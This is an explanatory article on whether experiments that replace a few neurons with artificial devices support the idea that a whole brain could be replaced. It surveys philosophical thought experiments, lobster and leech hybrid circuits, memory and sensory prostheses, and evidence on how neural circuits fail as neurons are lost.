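# Does Replacing Some Neurons with Artificial Substitutes Show That a Whole Brain Could Be Replaced?

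## What would it mean to infer whole-brain replacement from partial replacement?

Neural replacement means substituting an artificial device for one or more neurons, the cells that carry signals through the nervous system. Medicine already does something close to this on a small scale. A cochlear implant, for example, stimulates the auditory nerve with electrical pulses when sensory cells in the inner ear have died. Philosophers have for decades imagined replacing neurons one after another until none are left in the brain. To infer whole-brain replacement from partial replacement is to conclude, from the success of devices like the cochlear implant, that every neuron could in principle be replaced. Whether this follows depends on what the replacement has to preserve and on how the argument gets from a few neurons to all of them.

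### What a substitute would have to do

A human brain has somewhat fewer than a hundred billion neurons. In outline, each one receives signals from others at junctions called synapses, many of which are on its branching dendrites. Chemicals called neurotransmitters cross the synapse and open ion channels, pores in the cell's membrane, which changes the voltage across the membrane. If the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre, the axon, and triggers the release of neurotransmitter onto the next cells. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and think that much of learning and memory depends on it. Glia, the cells found among the neurons, support them and also influence their signalling.

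The outline omits details that may matter. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, notes that some dendrites fire local spikes and release neurotransmitter on their own, with little or no effect on the cell body, so the functional unit may sometimes be smaller than the neuron. Neurons also cannot survive without glia, inside or outside the brain.

A substitute is an artificial device meant to do the job of the neuron or group of neurons it replaces. The replaced fraction, f, is the share of a nervous system's neurons that are artificial, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Even a device that replaced a million neurons in a human brain would raise f to only about 0.00001.

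"The same job" can mean different things. A clinician may be satisfied if the patient can follow a conversation. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, set a much stricter standard, based on a system's functional organization ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). A description of this organization lists the system's components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and on inputs. It leaves out what the components are made of. The same brain has many such organizations, depending on the grain, which is how finely one divides up the parts and their states. At a very coarse grain, the two hemispheres might count as a two-component system, and many things that are nothing like a brain could share that organization. Chalmers therefore asks for a grain fine enough to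 fix everything the creature is disposed to do, and thinks the level of neurons probably suffices. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organization at that grain and are in corresponding states at the time. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin might have the same organization as someone awake but plainly not the same experiences.

A chip that cannot change with experience could match the original neuron's firing for an afternoon, but not for a year. Cao suggests counting a neuron's changes to itself among its outputs, since they alter how it will respond later. By that standard, a device can succeed clinically and still fall well short of the replacement that the thought experiments describe.

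### Two claims that come apart

The feasibility claim is that a fully replaced brain (f = 1) could function as the living one did. The consciousness claim is that if the brain's functions survived, consciousness would too, meaning that there would still be something it is like to be that creature.

The second claim is a conditional, and it can be true even if nobody could ever build the thing it describes. Chalmers defends it as the principle of organizational invariance, on which any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, a critique of Chalmers's case, notes that this is consistent with a world in which only neurons, glia and the like can realize a brain's organization. Cao doubts that anything very unlike a brain could do what a brain does, but takes no position on organizational invariance. By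 contrast, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, hold that a machine could mimic human emotion perfectly and still not be a subject of experience. That is probably a minority view among people who work on the question. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, whose median probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle was 90%, though the sample may well over-represent people who believe they are possible.

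Experiments with devices mainly test feasibility. Experimenters can record spikes, behaviour and what a subject reports, all of which are products of function. If a substitute does its job, the patient will say that everything looks normal, whether or not the experience has changed. Chalmers accepts this about an imagined experiment in which a switch swaps a piece of living brain for a silicon equivalent and back. He sees no point in running it because we already know that the subject would report no change, though he would still count that report as strong evidence for his principle. If a device fails to function, that is direct evidence against feasibility. It affects the consciousness claim only indirectly, because if no full set of substitutes could work, the claim might still be true but there would be no artificial human brain for it to apply to.

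### Where the thought experiment came from

The story of the gradually replaced brain began in a dispute about meaning, and experience became the main concern later. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used his Chinese Room argument to claim that running a program cannot by itself give a machine understanding. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, replied by imagining brain cells gradually replaced by integrated circuits, each programmed to keep the input-output function of the cell it replaced. Pylyshyn thought Searle's view implied that the person would go on talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. He presented this consequence as astonishing and as a reason to doubt the view.

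Steven Savitt took up the idea in a 1982 commentary on Searle, and Searle used a version of it the same year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument* also cites Cole and Foelber (1984) for this kind of thought experiment. It describes a patient, Otto, whose failing neurons are replaced one at a time with radio-controlled artificial ones, which Searle operates from inside the Chinese Room. In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) replaced the neurons of a man named Fred with homunculi, tiny people who each take over from one neuron. After about a trillion operations, none of the original brain is left, and most of the homunculi just call out to one another the state their neuron would have been in.

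Searle (1992), in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, describes a thought experiment he already calls an "old chestnut". Doctors put silicon chips into a patient's failing visual cortex, and sight returns. The brain keeps deteriorating and the doctors keep adding chips until they have replaced all of it. Searle describes several possible outcomes. In one, mental life continues unchanged. In another, experience shrinks to nothing while behaviour stays the same. In a third, the mind is intact but the body slowly becomes paralysed. Chalmers then turned the series of replacements into an argument for organizational invariance by asking what it would be like to have a partly replaced brain.

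Almost all of these authors stipulate that the substitutes work, which is reasonable given the questions they are asking. Chalmers says that if silicon could not duplicate a neuron's function, there would be no silicon isomorph, and the principle would be untouched. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) ask whether gradual replacement preserves personal identity any better than scanning a brain and building a copy, and they exclude practicality and flawed duplication from the paper's scope. Searle is the exception. He calls it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, though the passage gives no evidence for this. So forty-odd years of discussion have made the feasibility claim sound familiar but provide very little support for it. That support has to come from actual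 devices and an inference from them to f = 1.

### Getting from some to all

One such inference proceeds one neuron at a time. A brain with no substitutes works. If a brain with some number of substitutes works, it will still work with one more, because no single neuron matters that much. Applying this step about a hundred billion times leads to the conclusion that the brain at f = 1 works too.

This inference has the form of the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. The mistake is fairly easy to see in the case of the brain, because a difference too small to notice need not be zero. Suppose a brain's performance score starts at 100 and each substitute lowers the score by a billionth of a point. No realistic test would detect one replacement, or even a million, but after a hundred billion the score would be 0.

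Chalmers has a good answer to the heap objection as it applies to consciousness, but the answer does not carry over to feasibility. His argument allows that experience might fade along a continuum, and then gives separate reasons for thinking the halfway cases implausible. Mogensen, who writes out the step-by-step form of the argument for consciousness, agrees that Chalmers does not rely on the "one more" premise. Halfway cases of lost function, however, are plausible, since neurologists see patients every day whose brains work somewhat worse than they used to. The "one more" premise would hold if every substitute were an exact functional match, because there would be no errors to add up. But the inference would then depend on that exactness, and a test at small f that finds no noticeable difference cannot establish it.

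A second way to make the inference is to plot performance against f, find that the line is flat near f = 0, and extend it to the right. This is unreliable because very different curves agree over the range anyone has observed. Suppose performance is 1 − f¹⁰, where 1 is normal. The loss is one part in ten billion at f = 0.1 and still only about 0.1% at f = 0.5, but it reaches 35% at f = 0.9, and at f = 1 no performance is left. There is no reason to think that brains follow this formula. But the curve has no sudden drop, and an experimenter who worked only in the lower half of the range would struggle to tell it from a flat line.

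It also matters why the line is flat. If performance holds up because the remaining living tissue makes up for what the devices lack (compensation), then it depends on a resource that shrinks as f grows. The value of f also doesn't specify where the substitutes are. A thousand substitutes in the visual cortex give the same f as a thousand in the brainstem circuit that drives breathing, but we would expect different consequences if they worked badly.

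Even if any single neuron could be replaced while the others remain, it wouldn't follow that all of them could be replaced together. The remaining argument for whole-brain replacement depends on this inference. Similarly, a hospital ward might be able to cover any one nurse's shift with an agency nurse, partly because the regular nurses know where things are, know the patients, and catch the newcomer's mistakes. That doesn't show that the ward could run on agency nurses alone.

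Some things survive having all their parts replaced. A crew can change every plank of a ship over the years because each new plank bears load for its neighbours as the old one did. So whether the inference by parts happens to reach a true conclusion depends on whether a substitute gives its neighbours everything the original gave them, or works only because of what they give it. The thought experiments tend to obscure this. In Chalmers's series, the first chip needs transducers that convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. When a neighbouring neuron is also replaced, a plain digital link replaces the converters between the two chips, and by the end no chip in the brain has a living neighbour. That might make the engineering easier, but it also means that a device at f = 1 works in surroundings in which no isolated device has been tested.

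Wiley and Koene describe a variant in which billions of devices enter the brain, each observes its own neuron until it has modelled the neuron's behaviour, and a master switch then transfers control to all the devices at once. This would produce the same result as the slow method if the devices were perfect, but might not if they were imperfect. The slow method gives living tissue time to adjust at each stage, and later substitutes could copy neurons that had already adjusted, whereas no living tissue remains to adjust after the switch.

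Paul and Patricia Churchland, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on the Chinese Room, warned against assuming that a whole must lack what its parts lack. They pointed out that an English speaker's brain understands English, though none of its neurons does. The same caution applies to assuming that a brain made of substitutes must work because each substitute worked among neurons.

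### What would make the extrapolation sound

Results at small f support a conclusion about f = 1 only if the substitutes work whether their neighbours are living cells or other substitutes. To test this, experimenters would have to connect substitutes to each other. A solid patch in which most substitutes have only other substitutes as neighbours is better evidence about a whole brain than the same number scattered singly through living tissue, even though f is the same.

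Errors must also not compound. Suppose each stage of processing adds a small error. If each stage also shrinks the error passed to it by a tenth, the total never exceeds ten times the error added by a single stage, however many stages there are. If each stage instead enlarges the error passed to it by a tenth, one stage's error grows to more than a hundred times its original size after fifty stages. Whether a brain shrinks or enlarges errors is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from circuit to circuit.

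Finally, there must be no threshold between the tested range and f = 1 at which a small increase in f causes a large drop in performance. This is probably the hardest condition to check, because performance could stay flat until the threshold is reached. Measurements at much higher f would help, perhaps in an animal with few neurons. So would an explanation of why performance holds up that could also predict where it would fail. Exact substitutes would avoid the problem because function would be the same at every f, but small errors that are harmless with a thousand inexact substitutes may cause harm with a hundred billion.

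## What has been replaced so far, and how much did living tissue contribute?

To replace a neuron in the sense the thought experiments need, a device has to take over its place in a circuit. With the neuron gone or silent, the device must receive the inputs the neuron received, respond as the neuron would have, and pass the result to the same cells. Making a living cell fire covers only the last of these steps. Doctors and engineers use the word "replace" more loosely. A deep brain stimulator typically sends a stereotyped pattern of pulses into tissue that is still there, so it replaces nothing. Other devices bypass a damaged stretch of the nervous system by recording signals on one side and delivering signals on the other.

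By this standard, the closest cases come from lobsters and leeches, and most are more than twenty years old. Medical implants help many people but take over much less of what neurons do.

### Electronic neurons in a lobster

The California spiny lobster has a circuit of 14 neurons that drives the muscles around part of its stomach, moving shredded food into the digestive tract. The circuit sits in a small cluster of nerve cells called the stomatogastric ganglion, and it keeps producing its rhythm when physiologists remove the ganglion and pin it in a dish. Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), in *Physics and Medicine*, describe how their team at the University of California, San Diego, built an electronic neuron to replace one they had disabled. The parts cost $7.50, according to a UCSD press release (1999). After the team disabled the living neuron, the remaining cells oscillated too irregularly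 for the muscles to have used their signals, but adding the electronic neuron restored the natural rhythm.

The circuit could be that cheap because the team had found that the voltage of an isolated lobster neuron behaves as if only three or four variables govern it. They could therefore leave out most of the cell's ion channels and work with a short set of equations. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give the general form. With constants rounded from the group's later version, the three-variable model is:

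dx/dt = y + 3x² − x³ − 0.99z + 3.02

dy/dt = 1.01 − 5.01x² − y

dz/dt = 0.00215 × (3.97(x + 1.605) − z)

Here x is the voltage, y a fast current and z a slow one. The first two variables produce spikes. While the cell is firing, z rises slowly because of the small constant in front of the third equation. Since z enters the first equation with a minus sign, its rise eventually stops the firing. Then z falls until another burst can start. The later version adds a fourth, even slower variable to capture more of the irregular firing that these cells show in isolation.

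Connecting such a device to a living cell takes three steps, which run continuously:

1. A glass microelectrode inside the living neuron records its membrane voltage.
2. The apparatus compares that voltage with the electronic neuron's own and multiplies the difference by a chosen coupling strength. The result is the current that would flow if the two cells shared a natural electrical synapse, a direct connection between cell interiors.
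3. A second microelectrode injects that current into the living neuron, and the opposite current goes into the electronic one.

Each cell therefore affects the other from moment to moment. For chemical synapses, a computer calculates the current from a model of how neurotransmitter opens channels in the receiving cell. Physiologists call the computer-based method the dynamic clamp. It can create connections as well as neurons. The *Blue plaque review series* article on the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown describes how researchers used it to join two ordinary crab motor neurons with artificial inhibitory synapses and to give each cell an artificial membrane current. The pair then generated a rhythm.

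Accounts of the lobster experiment differ on how many neurons the artificial one worked with. The press release describes it working within a group of 14. Pinto and colleagues report more specifically that it replaced the AB neuron, the circuit's pacemaker, in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons, which dilate the chamber. By their description, the artificial neuron was one of three in the working group. It made up about 7% of the full circuit and roughly 0.001% of the lobster's nervous system, which has on the order of a hundred thousand neurons.

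A third is still a high local fraction, and the device was in a two-way loop with living cells. But the two PD neurons supplied their own tendency to burst, their natural coupling to each other, and their own ion pumps and channels, in a bath of lobster saline. Neurons from the same structure can have quite different waveforms, so the later apparatus included an adjustable amplifier that reshaped the electronic neuron's output to suit the particular living cell. The experimenters could also set the coupling strength. Tuning a substitute by hand for an experiment doesn't show that it could stay in tune for a lifetime. The team measured voltage in a dish and never tested whether a lobster could digest food with the device in place.

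### One at a time, or all together

Other groups had already put model neurons into the same circuit. In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-LeMasson, Marder and colleagues used a signal-processing board fast enough to run a model neuron in real time alongside living ones. Pinto and colleagues describe a related setup in which Gwendal Le Masson's group used a much more detailed model, with three compartments and eight kinds of ion channel, to replace three types of neuron in the lobster circuit. The resulting circuit reproduced many aspects of the rhythm accurately.

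They did this at different times, one neuron per test, so the results don't show that all the neurons could be replaced together. In a press release, the San Diego team said the next step was to replace each neuron in turn with an electronic one and see whether the network still worked. That would have taken f from 0 to 1 in a circuit small enough to check at every stage. A complete replacement does not seem to have followed.

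Later experiments built small circuits entirely from electronic neurons. Pinto and colleagues connected two electronic neurons and varied the electrical coupling between them. The pair moved between independent firing, synchronized bursts and alternating bursts, much as a pair of living neurons had in an earlier experiment. For chemical coupling, they had no closely matching measurements from living cells for comparison. Denker, Szücs and colleagues (2005), in *A network of electronic neural oscillators reproduces the dynamics*, then used three electronic neurons to imitate the lobster's whole pacemaker group. In circuits of two or three simple oscillators, substitutes therefore appear to work when their neighbours are also substitutes. But an electronic pacemaker group is only a model of the circuit until someone connects it to the rest of the ganglion.

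The living part of a hybrid circuit may also adjust during the experiment. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder added a model neuron to the lobster circuit, with settings that slowed the rhythm. Over the following hours, the living cells raised their frequency again. The model neuron didn't replace a living one, but the circuit still compensated with only 14 cells and no brain involved. If a hybrid circuit has a healthy rhythm after several hours, some of the credit may therefore belong to the living cells rather than the device.

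### A leech neuron, and part of a thalamus

Aliaga, Busca and colleagues (2003), in *Electronic neuron within a ganglion of a leech (Hirudo medicinalis)*, built a device to stand in for a leech P cell, a neuron that responds to pressure on the skin. They tested it on one well-studied connection, from the P cell to another neuron called AP. In the device's artificial chemical synapse, each electronic spike raised a voltage that represented the amount of neurotransmitter, and this voltage then leaked away. An S-shaped function converted the voltage into a conductance that levelled off at high amounts of transmitter. The circuit multiplied this conductance by a term that depended on the AP cell's voltage to calculate the current to inject.

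The researchers stimulated either the living P cell or the device with trains of brief pulses, 66 milliseconds apart, and recorded the AP cell. Once they had adjusted the electronic settings properly, the AP cell fired the same number of spikes at the same times in both cases. That match alone could just mean that a device with enough adjustable settings can fit a recording. Better evidence came when they shifted the AP cell's voltage and its responses to the living cell and to the device changed in a similar way.

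Still, the device took over one connection. The living P cell remained in the ganglion for comparison, and pulses from a stimulator replaced pressure on the skin. A leech ganglion has about 200 pairs of neurons, so even a complete substitute for one P cell would replace about 0.25% of the ganglion's neurons and less than 0.01% of those in the animal's nervous system.

Aliaga and colleagues take the earlier lobster work to suggest that a device need not copy every biological aspect of a cell to reproduce relevant collective behaviour. That seems right for circuits that produce a rhythm, as the lobster circuit does, because many different mechanisms can generate a repeating pattern. The lobster work is weaker evidence about circuits that store memories.

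Hybrid circuits have also included mammalian neurons. The thalamus relays sensory signals to the cerebral cortex, and inhibitory neurons feed back onto its relay cells and control how much gets through. Le Masson and colleagues (2002), in *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, rebuilt this circuit in a dish from living neurons and artificial components, with simulated input from the retina. When the inhibitory feedback exceeded a critical strength, the circuit tended to oscillate and the relay output stopped following the retinal input. The hybrid reproduced a recognizable feature of how a thalamus gates signals. The result also shows that copying individual cells well would not be enough, because the same cells can pass or lose a signal depending on how strongly they are connected.

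The artificial part can make up a large share of a tiny loop like this, giving a high local value of f, mostly because the loop contains very little living tissue. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* explains that the method relies on electrodes inside cells, which limited such hybrids to one or a few living neurons.

### The hippocampal memory prosthesis

The device closest to a substitute for part of a human brain is a memory prosthesis for the hippocampus, a structure the brain needs to form new memories. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* defines this prosthesis as a closed-loop system that bypasses damaged parts of the hippocampus. Within the hippocampus, a region called CA3 sends signals to a region called CA1. Electrodes record spikes in CA3, a mathematical model predicts the spikes CA1 should produce in response, and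 other electrodes stimulate the tissue in that pattern.

The model is a statistical summary of how spikes in one group of neurons lead to spikes in another. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, a review of the field, incoming spikes produce a simulated voltage, which is modified by noise and the after-effects of earlier output spikes, and a new spike occurs when the voltage crosses a threshold. The model predicts the spikes of particular CA1 neurons from those of particular CA3 neurons. But it covers only the cells that the electrodes record, so it falls far short of the functional isomorph that Chalmers had in mind.

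The rat experiments look most like replacement. Researchers chemically disrupted the link between CA3 and CA1 in rats that had learned to remember one item during a delay and then choose the other. According to the review, the rats succeeded less than half the time without the device and over 90% of the time with it. This is a large effect, and the device had to carry information to produce it, but that information concerned a small set of choices on one task.

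The human studies are different because nobody disabled anything. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues published the first results on human memory, from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. Patients saw images and later had to pick them out from others. Their scores improved by a little over a third with stimulation derived from the model. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that such patterns worked significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency. Without that comparison, one could suspect that any mild stimulation of the hippocampus at the right moment would help.

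Later results have been more mixed. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested fixed stimulation patterns meant to help patients remember particular categories of image. Memory performance changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category. It improved in nearly two-thirds of those cases and worsened in the rest.

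The device replaced none of the hippocampus in these patients, so strictly f was zero. The electrodes recorded from a small sample of cells in regions that contain millions, and all of those cells stayed in place. Living tissue also supplied the template for the stimulation patterns, which researchers built from trials in which the patient had remembered successfully. In effect, they were playing back the activity of the patient's own hippocampus. Living cells in CA1 still had to respond to the pulses, and the rest of the brain had to store and later retrieve the memory.

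*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, a paper from the laboratories that developed the device, acknowledges that stimulation that depends on the surviving network may stop working as disease progresses, and that a true prosthesis would then have to replace the output of the hippocampus as well as bypass the damage. Nobody has done this in a person. A 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls current approaches to memory devices "largely exploratory".

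### Cochlear implants and the brain that learns to use them

Of these devices, cochlear implants have by far the longest record and give the best evidence about compensation by living tissue. A healthy inner ear has around 3,500 inner hair cells, which turn vibration into signals for the auditory nerve, and about 12,000 outer hair cells, which amplify the vibration. An implant has one to two dozen electrodes. A processor behind the ear splits sound into frequency bands and drives each electrode according to the loudness of one band, so most of the fine detail in the sound never reaches the nerve.

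Hair cells are sensory receptors and do not count as neurons, so a cochlear implant also leaves f at zero. The implant replaces the first stage of hearing, with each electrode standing in for well over a hundred inner hair cells.

When audiologists first switch on a cochlear implant, many adults hear speech as beeps or a robotic voice. Their word-recognition scores usually improve most in the first three to six months, and sometimes keep improving more slowly for a year or more. Many can eventually use a telephone. The electrodes don't change during this time, so the natural explanation is that the brain learns to interpret a crude signal.

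Some of the improvement over those months must come from better settings, because audiologists reprogram the processor several times. Experiments with simulated implants separate the effect of the settings from changes in the listener. In 1999 Stuart Rosen and colleagues in London processed speech to imitate an implant whose misplaced electrodes deliver each band of sound to a part of the ear that normally handles higher frequencies. People with normal hearing at first recognized about 1% of the words in sentences processed this way. After nine 20-minute training sessions, they recognized about 30%. The processing had not changed, so the whole improvement came from the listeners.

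The results of a cochlear implant also depend on the brain's history. Children born deaf who get an implant as toddlers often develop good spoken language, but people born deaf who get their first implant as adults seldom learn to follow speech by sound alone, even with equivalent hardware. This difference would be hard to explain if the implant supplied most of the function.

Hearing tends to be worse when the electrodes are placed further along the pathway from the ear to the brain. For patients with no working auditory nerve, surgeons can implant electrodes that stimulate the cochlear nucleus, the first relay in the brainstem. Most users of these brainstem implants hear sounds and find lip-reading easier, but comparatively few understand speech without seeing the speaker. Electrode position doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because tumours and surgery have damaged the brainstem in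 many of these patients. Still, we would expect poorer results if each layer of living tissue that a device skips had been contributing to hearing.

So the success of cochlear implants is mainly evidence that brains tolerate bad input, and full replacement would remove the tissue that does the learning. In principle, substitutes might one day learn as well, and a brain made of them could then compensate for bad input itself. Cochlear implants are no evidence for this, because their electrodes do not learn.

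### The PRIMA retinal implant

PRIMA is a chip 2 millimetres square with 378 light-sensitive pixels. Surgeons place it under the retina of people with an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration, in which the photoreceptors at the centre of the retina die. The patient wears glasses with a camera, and the glasses project the image onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each pixel turns the light into a small current, which stimulates the bipolar cells, the retinal cells that normally receive signals from the photoreceptors.

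In a European trial that Frank Holz and colleagues published in October 2025, 38 people received the implant and 32 completed a year of follow-up. Twenty-six of the 32 gained at least 10 letters on a standard eye chart, which the trial had defined as a clinically meaningful improvement. Before the operation, their central vision had been too poor for ordinary reading.

Biologists usually class photoreceptors as neurons, so PRIMA is a rare example of a medical device that replaces neurons. The area under the chip would normally hold a few hundred thousand of the eye's roughly one hundred million photoreceptors, so each pixel substitutes for about a thousand cells. Together, the photoreceptors it replaces make up a few millionths of the whole nervous system. Photoreceptors are also unusually good candidates for replacement, since their main input is light, which a camera can detect. A device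 in the middle of the cortex would have to take its input from thousands of other neurons.

Everything downstream of the photoreceptors was alive. Bipolar cells received the current, the remaining layers of the retina processed it, and the optic nerve carried the signal to a visual cortex with decades of visual experience. The patients also trained for months to interpret the implant's signals. The glasses can magnify the image, which lets users read letters that 378 pixels could not otherwise resolve, so the eye-chart result reflects the combined contribution of the chip, the magnification and the patient.

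### The newest artificial neurons

Recent work has concentrated on making the devices more like neurons. In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues built analog circuits whose individual ion-channel settings came from models of living cells, aiming to make them respond to incoming signals as the biological neurons would. Two devices from 2025 and 2026 attracted headlines about artificial neurons that "talk" to living cells.

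Engineers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst published the first in September 2025. It uses protein filaments from a bacterium to make a memristor, a component whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The circuit builds up charge, fires, returns to rest and pauses before it can fire again. UMass Amherst reports that the circuit's signal is about 0.1 volts, close to that of a living neuron. The team also added sensors that change the circuit's behaviour in response to sodium or the neurotransmitter dopamine, an advance on the lobster and leech devices, which used only voltage and current.

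The living cells in the experiment, however, were beating human heart muscle cells, not neurons. Refractor's *Artificial neuron melds electronics and biology to function like the real thing* reports that the researchers connected the device to these cells and detected the change in their activity when they added the drug norepinephrine. The Debrief's *Scientists Build Artificial Neurons from Bacteria That Communicate Like Real Brain Cells* describes signals passing only from the cells to the circuit, although it presents this as two-way communication. It also quotes the researchers calling the link "preliminary".

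The second device works in the opposite direction. A team at Northwestern University printed artificial neurons from inks that contain flakes of molybdenum disulfide and graphene. Passing a current through the printed material creates a narrow conducting path, which produces a sudden pulse. The team could adjust the device to produce single spikes, continuous firing or bursts. Northwestern University's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* (April 2026) reports that the team's colleagues applied these signals to slices of mouse cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and reliably triggered activity in the living neurons. An earlier conference abstract on the same work, *Multi-Order Complexity Spiking Neurons Enabled by Printed MoS2 Memristive Nanosheet Networks* (Hadke, Klingler and colleagues, 2024), reports that the stimulation produced both spikes and neurotransmitter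 release at synapses.

An ordinary laboratory stimulator can also make neurons in a slice fire, but the new device is a small printed component that generates pulses with a lifelike shape and speed by itself. No neuron had been removed from the mouse slice for the device to replace, and the published descriptions don't suggest that activity in the slice determined when the device fired. In Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*, Timothée Levi, a bioelectronics researcher outside the team, said that such devices can control living neurons briefly but not yet for long periods. Mark Hersam, who led the Northwestern study, said that the field still has to combine its separate components into working circuits.

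*Memristive synapses connect brain and silicon spiking neurons* (2020) demonstrated, on a small scale, memristor-based connections that carried signals in both directions between silicon neurons and brain neurons. But neither of the recent headline devices has restored the activity of a neural circuit that had lost a neuron, as the cheap analog circuit in the lobster did in 1999. Components have improved a great deal since then, but the fraction of neurons replaced has hardly changed.

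### The cases side by side

The shares in this table are rough estimates. If a device worked alongside living neurons but did not replace missing ones, f is zero, however useful the device was.

| Case | What the device took over | Share of the system | What researchers measured | What living tissue supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster, electronic neuron | The pacemaker neuron | 1 of 3 cells in the isolated group; 7% of the circuit; f ≈ 0.00001 | Return of the normal voltage rhythm | Bursting and natural coupling of the other cells |
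| Lobster, digital model neurons | One neuron per test, of three types | About 7% of the circuit at a time | Accuracy of the rhythm | The rest of the circuit |
| Leech, electronic neuron | One connection of a pressure-sensing neuron | At most 0.25% of a ganglion | Number and timing of spikes in the receiving cell | The receiving cell's whole response |
| Hybrid thalamic circuit | Part of a relay and feedback loop | Much of a loop of a few cells; almost none of a thalamus | How well output followed simulated retinal input | The living cells' own dynamics |
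| Hippocampal prosthesis, rats | The signal from CA3 to CA1 | A small sample of the pathway | Success on a delayed-choice task | Inputs, surviving CA1 cells, storage and recall |
| Hippocampal prosthesis, people | Nothing; it added stimulation | f = 0 | Memory for images | The template for the stimulation and nearly all of the memory process |
| Cochlear implant | Hair cells, which are not neurons | Most of one ear's sensory input; f = 0 | Word recognition | The auditory nerve, and months of learning to read a crude signal |
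| PRIMA retinal implant | Photoreceptors in the central retina | Under 1% of one eye's photoreceptors; f of a few millionths | Letters read on an eye chart | The remaining retina, the visual cortex and months of training |
| Protein-nanowire neuron (2025) | Nothing; it detected signals from heart cells | f = 0 | The device's response to changes in the cells | The signal itself |
| Printed neuron (2026) | Nothing; it drove neurons in a slice | f = 0 | Spikes and neurotransmitter release | The entire response to the pulses |

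## As neurons are lost, do brains fail gradually or suddenly?

The worst possible substitute for a neuron is a dummy, an inert object that does nothing. A brain with some dummies in it is a brain that has lost some neurons. Scientists know a fair amount about such brains, and their findings suggest roughly how many dummies a nervous system could contain before anyone noticed.

A hypothetical circuit of 100 neurons works normally as long as at least 70 of them work. An engineer replaces 20 neurons with new devices, and the circuit carries on as before. This would happen if the devices worked perfectly, but also if they did nothing, because the 80 remaining neurons are enough. The circuit would tolerate up to 30 devices that did nothing, but it would fail at the 31st.

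Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. With 20 devices in place, the circuit is certain to work whether they are perfect or dummies, so the ratio is 1/1 = 1. A ratio of 1 is no reason to change one's mind, so someone who gave the devices a one-in-five chance of being perfect before the test should give them the same chance afterwards.

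Real circuits vary in how much reserve they have, which makes a success slightly stronger evidence. Suppose that one circuit in ten has so little reserve that 20 dummies would stop it. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Successes in ten separate circuits have a combined ratio of about 2.9, which is still weak evidence.

The sharp cut-off at 70 is an assumption. Real nervous systems might decline steadily from the first lost neuron, in which case a careful test at small f would expose a dummy.

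### Killing breathing neurons one at a time

The closest experiment to this imaginary test was on the pre-Bötzinger complex, a small region of the brainstem that generates the rhythm of breathing in. In *Laser ablation of Dbx1 neurons in the pre-Bötzinger complex stops inspiratory rhythm*, Wang, Hayes and colleagues (2014) used brainstem slices less than half a millimetre thick from newborn mice, which keep producing a breathing rhythm in a dish. They recorded this rhythm from a nerve that helps keep the airway open. They used a fluorescent label to mark the class of neurons they suspected of generating the rhythm, then destroyed these neurons one by one with a laser, in random order.

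The rhythm stopped for good after the team had destroyed an average of 85 neurons, with a range of 42 to 137 across five slices. They estimated the whole population at 564, so the average loss was about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 22%. The population estimate is fairly rough, because their software had found about 705 candidate cells per slice and they assumed that a fifth of these were glia or neurons that only pass the rhythm on. In eight control slices, they destroyed the same class of neuron about a tenth of a millimetre away. The rhythm neither slowed nor stopped, even after they had gone through every target, more than 900 in one slice.

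The reserve was therefore small, but the rhythm showed signs of failing before it stopped. It slowed to nearly half its original rate within the first dozen or so kills, then kept slowing and became irregular. Whether the decline looks sudden depends on the measurement. Checking only whether the slice still had a rhythm could not have distinguished a dozen dummies from a dozen good substitutes, but timing the bursts probably could have.

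An intact animal may tolerate losing more of these neurons, because the slices lacked the excitation that the region normally receives from elsewhere in the brainstem and from the lungs. When Wang and colleagues gave failing slices a dose of substance P, a natural signalling molecule that excites these neurons, the rhythm came back for a few minutes. In *Dbx1 Pre-Bötzinger Complex Interneurons Comprise the Core Inspiratory Oscillator for Breathing*, Vann, Pham and colleagues (2018) used light to silence the same class of neuron in awake adult mice, and breathing slowed or stopped. This confirms that the neurons matter in a living animal, but silencing them as a group can't show how many the animal could lose one at a time.

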